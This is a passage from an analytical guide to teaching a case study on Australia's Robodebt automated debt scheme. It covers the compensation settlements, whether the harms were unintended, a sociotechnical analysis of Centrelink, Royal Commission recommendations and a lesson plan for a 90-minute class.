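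That makes about A$1,875 million, of which less than half was money paid to anyone. Only the A$112 million went beyond undoing the debts.

The compensation later looked too small. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* explains that the class members' lawyers had lacked important evidence that came out at the Royal Commission. In 2024 two members tried to appeal against the first settlement, and the parties agreed on a new one. The court approved it on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Without admitting liability, the government will pay another A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the scheme. Under the proposed division, A$71.25 million of the compensation would go to the company that funded the class action, leaving about A$403.6 million for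 claimants.

Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 claimants have registered. They can take a fixed payment of no more than A$1,750, according to the notice, or wait for an individual assessment. People who lost someone close can claim for psychiatric illness if a Robodebt debt materially contributed to the death. People again get nothing if DHS worked out all their debts from information they had supplied. Garbutt-Young puts the scheme's total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion, which is close to the sum of the two settlements. On that reckoning, the cost includes about A$1.76 billion in refunds and abandoned debts, money the government was never entitled to.

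### Whether the consequences were unintended

The teaching case uses the phrase "unintended consequences" in its title and its last question. In an earlier research article, the authors also place Robodebt among the "negative unintended consequences" of algorithmic decision-making, while calling the worst of them destructive. Yet the case's reference list includes Peter Whiteford's 2021 article "Debt by design", and the inquiries have since made it harder to avoid asking whether the consequences were unintended.

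Officials and ministers intended some of the harm, at least in the sense that they chose to put pressure on people. They meant recipients to disprove debts themselves. In June 2018 Michael Keenan, Tudge's successor, approved orders to stop people with Robodebt debts from leaving the country, and wrote, "We can go harder with this measure." The government also meant to embarrass recipients who complained in public.

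The government foresaw or ignored other harm. DHS knew in 2014 that debts calculated by averaging income rarely matched those that staff calculated by hand. By July 2017 Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families saw the scheme as a factor, but he did not order a comprehensive review.

The deception about legality belongs in neither group because the system did not cause it. Withnell misled DSS before the software existed. Wilson misled the Ombudsman to protect the scheme once it was running, which helped prolong the harm.

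The best defence of the phrase is that it describes what people intended. No inquiry found that anyone set out to invent debts or drive people to despair. The Royal Commission found no evidence that the two DHS officials who developed the idea in 2014 knew then that averaging, as the scheme would use it, was unlawful. The government wanted savings, and nobody could have intended the enormous bill it ended up with. The phrase also makes the case useful to managers elsewhere, who are more likely to recognise themselves in a well-meant project that went wrong than in a conspiracy.

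But the false debts were part of how the scheme was supposed to make money. The commission concluded that the government could not have achieved the promised savings without averaging, and DHS had good reason to know that averaging produced wrong amounts. Because the plan depended on averaging for its revenue, the method's known errors are hard to call a side effect. The phrase also suggests that better foresight would have been enough to prevent the harm, but lawyers, staff and welfare groups had already given plenty of warning.

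The second argument is stronger on the debts and the reversed onus. "Unintended" still fits the overloaded call centres and the final cost. It fits the distress and the deaths only until the first half of 2017, because after that ministers and senior officials knew what harm people were blaming on the scheme and kept it going.

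## Teaching with the case: its four questions and their use in class

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues take their sociotechnical lens partly from Harold Leavitt but mention only "social and technical components". Leavitt divided an organisation into four connected parts, and a class will get further with all four on the board:

- task: the work the organisation does
- structure: who has authority, and who answers for what
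- people: the staff, with their skills and attitudes
- technology: the tools they use

In *Robodebt: A Socio-Technical Case Study of Public Sector Information Systems Failure* (2024), Clarke, Michael and Abbas use the same four parts. They take the parts from Bostrom and Heinen, who argued in 1977 that designers dealt with technology and tasks but neglected people and structure.

Delegating a decision to an algorithm changes all four. The technology had picked out files for officers to review, but with the OCI it decided debts. Officers' task changed from investigating to directing callers to a website, and staff now had to explain calculations they had not made. The structure changed too, because Centrelink was still legally responsible for establishing each debt, but its officers no longer did that work.

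### How Centrelink's social and technical parts changed

The first question is about changes "over the course of events", so a good answer needs more than a comparison of before and after. The case has enough detail for such an answer.

| Part | Launch of the OCI, 2016 | Revised versions, 2017–18 | After the court case, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Software compares records, averages income and sends letters | Letters disclose the averaging, and the online portal offers more guidance | DHS freezes automated debt collection |
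| Task | Staff send people to the website; recipients find payslips and enter data | Much the same, with better instructions | DHS reviews the debts it raised with the system |
| People | Overworked staff lose morale, and some leave | DHS hires temporary helpline staff and gives employees more training | No details in the case |
| Structure | Recipients have to disprove debts | DHS consults welfare groups but leaves the onus on recipients | DHS takes back the onus |

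This supports the answer that DHS changed the technology first and dealt with the other parts only when they began to fail. Even then, it mostly fixed letters, web pages and staffing, and did not change the onus of proof until 2019.

A rival answer is that managers changed the task and the structure first. The debts that staff raised by hand in 2015 support this answer, but the case does not mention them. Nathan Kearney, a musician who said it took five years to recover from a Robodebt debt, took a similar view in Context's *Australian Robodebt scandal shows the risk of rule by algorithm*. Kearney said "It is the people", blaming those who created the system and allowed its use.

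One weakness of the lens that a lecturer should bring up is that it can leave out people outside the organisation. The question is about "the Centrelink agency", but recipients did much of the new work, and a diagram of the agency alone would make that transfer of work look like a saving. Clarke, Michael and Abbas address this by adding people outside the organisation who have to use the system, and "usees", who never use it but are affected by it, such as a recipient's dependants.

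The other weakness is that the lens concerns how well the parts fit together, which has little to do with whether the result is lawful. Even if DHS had trained every officer, answered every call and built an excellent website, so that the four parts worked together smoothly, the system would still have produced invalid debts.

### Why the government kept using the system

The case gives students much less evidence for this question. They can argue that the government was committed to the system because money was coming in, it had promised a crackdown, and Alan Tudge had said publicly that the system was working. Each round of improvements also gave the government a reason to continue. The question calls the system "fundamentally flawed and beyond repair", but in 2019 ministers could point to an Ombudsman's report that found "significant progress". This explanation is close to the idea of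 lock-in in the authors' research article.

Whiteford (2021), whom the case cites, explains the same behaviour differently, arguing that Robodebt was unlike the policy failures in earlier research, partly because the government ignored evidence from as early as 2017 that the scheme was unlawful. On this view, ministers and officials carried on because the scheme was doing what they wanted, not because they were trapped.

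*How much damage can a politicized public service do* summarises a report that Andrew Podger, a former public service commissioner, wrote for the Royal Commission. It describes experts who were afraid to give warnings, and senior officials so keen to please ministers that they ignored their specialists. Moynihan points to officials measuring success by gross savings rather than accuracy. Clarke, Michael and Abbas tentatively suggest that the agency was "beguiled by the promise of transformative digitalisation". The year of raising debts by hand counts against that last explanation, at least as the main one.

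The case doesn't provide enough evidence to choose between these explanations. Its evidence on motives is mainly one remark by a minister in January 2017, and it includes no internal documents or interviews with the people who made the decisions. "Unshakeable commitment" describes how the decision-makers behaved, which all of these explanations predict. A good student would state as fact that the government kept defending the scheme, and present the reasons as conjecture.

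How officials handled legal advice is better evidence. People afraid of displeasing ministers have a reason to keep unfavourable advice quiet, but people merely attached to a project might still want to know whether it is lawful. The Royal Commission's evidence about DSS and DHS therefore fits Podger's account fairly well, though we can conclude less from it about the ministers.

### Why it took until 2019 to stop it

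According to the text, the people affected had little power and faced the system one at a time. A recipient had to understand an unexplained debt, find old records and learn how to appeal, and winning an appeal helped nobody else. The case quotes a student about feeling alone, which is good evidence of this isolation. Clarke, Michael and Abbas mention a theory that ranks the people affected by a project according to their power, the legitimacy of their claims and the urgency of their needs. Robodebt's recipients had legitimate and urgent claims but little power, and managers tend to listen to those with power.

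Moynihan also describes how recipients using the website had to scroll through a legalistic document and click "Next". Text at the bottom explained that clicking meant admitting the overpayment and agreeing to repay it, so people who skimmed the page, as most people do, lost the chance to contest the debt.

But one could also argue that society responded quickly. According to Moynihan, the Australian Council of Social Service asked the government to suspend the scheme in December 2016, about three months after the OCI went into full operation. By mid-2017 a union, legal services, journalists, an online movement and a Senate committee had all criticised it. On this view, the critics responded early but lacked a court's power to force the government to stop, and the test case did not begin until 2019.

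The teaching case does not explain why nobody brought a test case sooner, but two recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme suggest possible reasons. It asked the government to consider legal services' public interest work when funding them, and the tribunal's replacement to publish important first-level welfare decisions where people could easily find them. Recipients could rarely pay for a test case themselves, and a lawyer who cannot see that other people are winning has less reason to start one. Clarke, Michael and Abbas report that DHS also resisted requests for information from recipients' lawyers. These are plausible causes of the delay, but nobody has shown how much each one mattered.

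### Which practices would have prevented the harm

For the last question, students recommend practices that would have avoided the harm if DHS had followed them from the start. Most will reverse the failures listed in the case and recommend that the agency consult the ATO, lawyers and unions, test for overcalculated debts, have a person check each letter, explain the averaging, print a phone number and keep the onus on itself.

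The authors have given similar advice in public. In its 2022 article, the University of Queensland advises managers to test an algorithm's accuracy before release and periodically afterwards, to pay attention to negative feedback, and to use technology to support expert staff rather than disempower them. Speaking to the Australian National University, Shirley Gregor recommended user testing of online portals and thorough risk analysis.

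Rinta-Kahila told Context that welfare systems should have "human supervision, human intervention" and a high level of discretion. Discretion matters most, since the officer who handled Deanna Amato's debt had very little. Gregor's example of a better arrangement is a New Zealand child protection agency whose staff could override an algorithm case by case.

This advice does not directly include checking whether the law allows the decision managers want to automate, although the University of Queensland criticises DHS for leaving out legal experts. When Moynihan taught Robodebt to graduate public policy students, the first lesson on the class's list was "Establish legal basis for project".

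Even that would not have been enough, because DSS had legal advice in 2014 and officials kept it from people who needed it. The table lists five recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, with an estimate of how each would have worked against officials who withheld advice.

| Recommendation | Closest item on a student's list | Likely effect on the hidden advice |
|---|---|---|
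| 12.3: consult peak advocacy bodies before changing the social security system | Consult outside groups | Small. Welfare groups objected anyway, and they did not have the advice |
| 13.1: consult frontline staff genuinely on new programs | Listen to Centrelink staff | Small. Staff could report wrong debts, but the advice was in another department |
| 17.1: consider a legal framework for automation, with clear routes to review, plain explanations and open business rules | Explain the averaging | Large. Outside lawyers could have compared the rule with the Act for themselves |
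| 17.2: consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions | Test for accuracy | Moderate. Auditors could have exposed wrong debts, but lawfulness is not among the concerns the recommendation lists |
| 21.1: impose a legal duty to help the Ombudsman | Usually none | Moderate, but not until the Ombudsman investigated in 2017 |

Publishing the business rules looks strongest because it doesn't depend on officials handing over legal advice. Terry Carney and other critics worked out from the method and the legislation that averaging was unlawful. If DHS had published the rule in 2015, the critics could have worked this out before the OCI existed.

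Parliament has already acted on recommendation 21.1. Agency heads and their staff must now use their "best endeavours" to assist the Ombudsman, as Fellows explains in *Bills Digest No. 22, 2024-25*. The duty began on 15 February 2025, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*. In *Action to stop Robodebt happening again*, the then Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, said the change "helps ensure this can never happen again". That is optimistic, because officials prepared to mislead the Ombudsman might also break a duty to assist, and the duty does not oblige the Ombudsman to publish doubts about the law.

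Students should also see recommendations 15.1 to 15.3, which cover ministers' approval of a policy. These would require a proposal to state whether it needed new legislation. Any legal advice on that question would go with the proposal to other agencies and Cabinet ministers, who would also be told whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own legal service, had reviewed the advice and agreed. In March 2015 this would probably have put the DSS advice in front of the ministers who approved Robodebt. Officials could still have claimed that the advice concerned an earlier version of the plan, which is roughly what DSS told the Ombudsman two years later. But they would have had to make that claim to Cabinet, with another lawyer checking.

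A more sceptical student could reject the question and argue that no list of good practices would have worked. Clarke, Michael and Abbas come close to this view: they say the Robodebt story refutes the "comfortable assumptions" that standards, legal compliance and training prevent such failures, and they worry that power can override even basic consultation. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, finds that the reforms since 2023 protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of harm from automated decisions. The sceptic is right about practices that managers are free to ignore, but the argument is weaker against open business rules and compulsory disclosure to Cabinet, because these give people outside the project the means to stop it.

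### Evidence of classroom use

No public teaching note, course listing or classroom evaluation for the case has been found, so it is unclear how widely lecturers use it or whether its four questions work well in class. A teaching note may still exist, since publishers often withhold them from students.

Citation counts do not measure how widely the case is taught, because assigning it to students does not add a citation. The Australian National University's 2026 pages list 24 Scopus citations for the teaching case by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues and 87 for their research article.

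### Other Robodebt teaching materials

Moynihan and four co-authors have written a teaching case for the Better Government Lab. Moynihan reports having taught Robodebt "a couple of times", which is modest evidence of use but more than there is for the 2023 case. Moynihan's analysis draws on the Royal Commission's report and two ideas from public administration. "Clawback logic" is the drive to recover money the state believes it paid wrongly, and "administrative burden" is the time and effort people spend dealing with government and the distress it causes them. This approach suits public policy students, who need to discuss ministers, targets and burdens more than software.

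The study by Clarke, Michael and Abbas is 42 pages long, compared with seven for the 2023 case. They intended it partly as an educational resource, and Clarke's website offers an earlier version free for education. It uses the Royal Commission's report and covers 2014 to 2023, so it corrects the 2023 case's late start. But it is a research article with its own interpretations, and undergraduates who read it first may repeat them. It would work better as preparation for the lecturer or as reading for a master's course in information systems. It predates the NACC's findings of March 2026.

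*Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024), which is based directly on evidence from the commission's hearings, is another option for training public servants. The 2023 case is still the most practical choice for a single class on information systems, because students can read it in half an hour and have to work out the answers themselves.

### A plan for one 90-minute class

Students should read the 2023 text before the later findings. If they start with the findings, they are likely to blame everything on dishonest officials and never work through the design. Before class, the lecturer should warn them that the case quotes someone describing suicidal thoughts, and give them details of support services.

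1. **Changes at Centrelink (20 minutes).** Four groups take one of Leavitt's parts each and trace it through 2016, 2017–18 and 2019. The lecturer then reveals that staff raised averaged debts by hand in 2015, and asks what has to change in their answers.
2. **Motives and delay (20 minutes).** Each student writes one sentence on why the government continued, and underlines the words in the case that support it. Many will find very little to underline. Half the class then argues that society was slow to respond, and the other half that it responded quickly but had no power.
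3. **Prevention (10 minutes).** Each group writes down five practices and hands in the list.
4. **The later findings (20 minutes).** The lecturer hands out a single page that corrects the case's errors about the court and the starting year. It also covers the 2014 legal advice, the March 2015 Cabinet proposal, the misleading of the Ombudsman, the tribunal ruling of March 2017 and the NACC's findings on all six people.
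5. **Prevention again (20 minutes).** The groups get their lists back. For each practice, they name the person who would have had to act on it and decide whether that person could have buried the legal advice anyway. They cross out the practices that fail, then compare what is left with recommendations 15.1 to 15.3, 17.1 and 21.1.

For homework, students expand their sentence on the government's motives into 300 words, marking which claims are based on the 2023 case, which are based on the later findings and which are still guesses.
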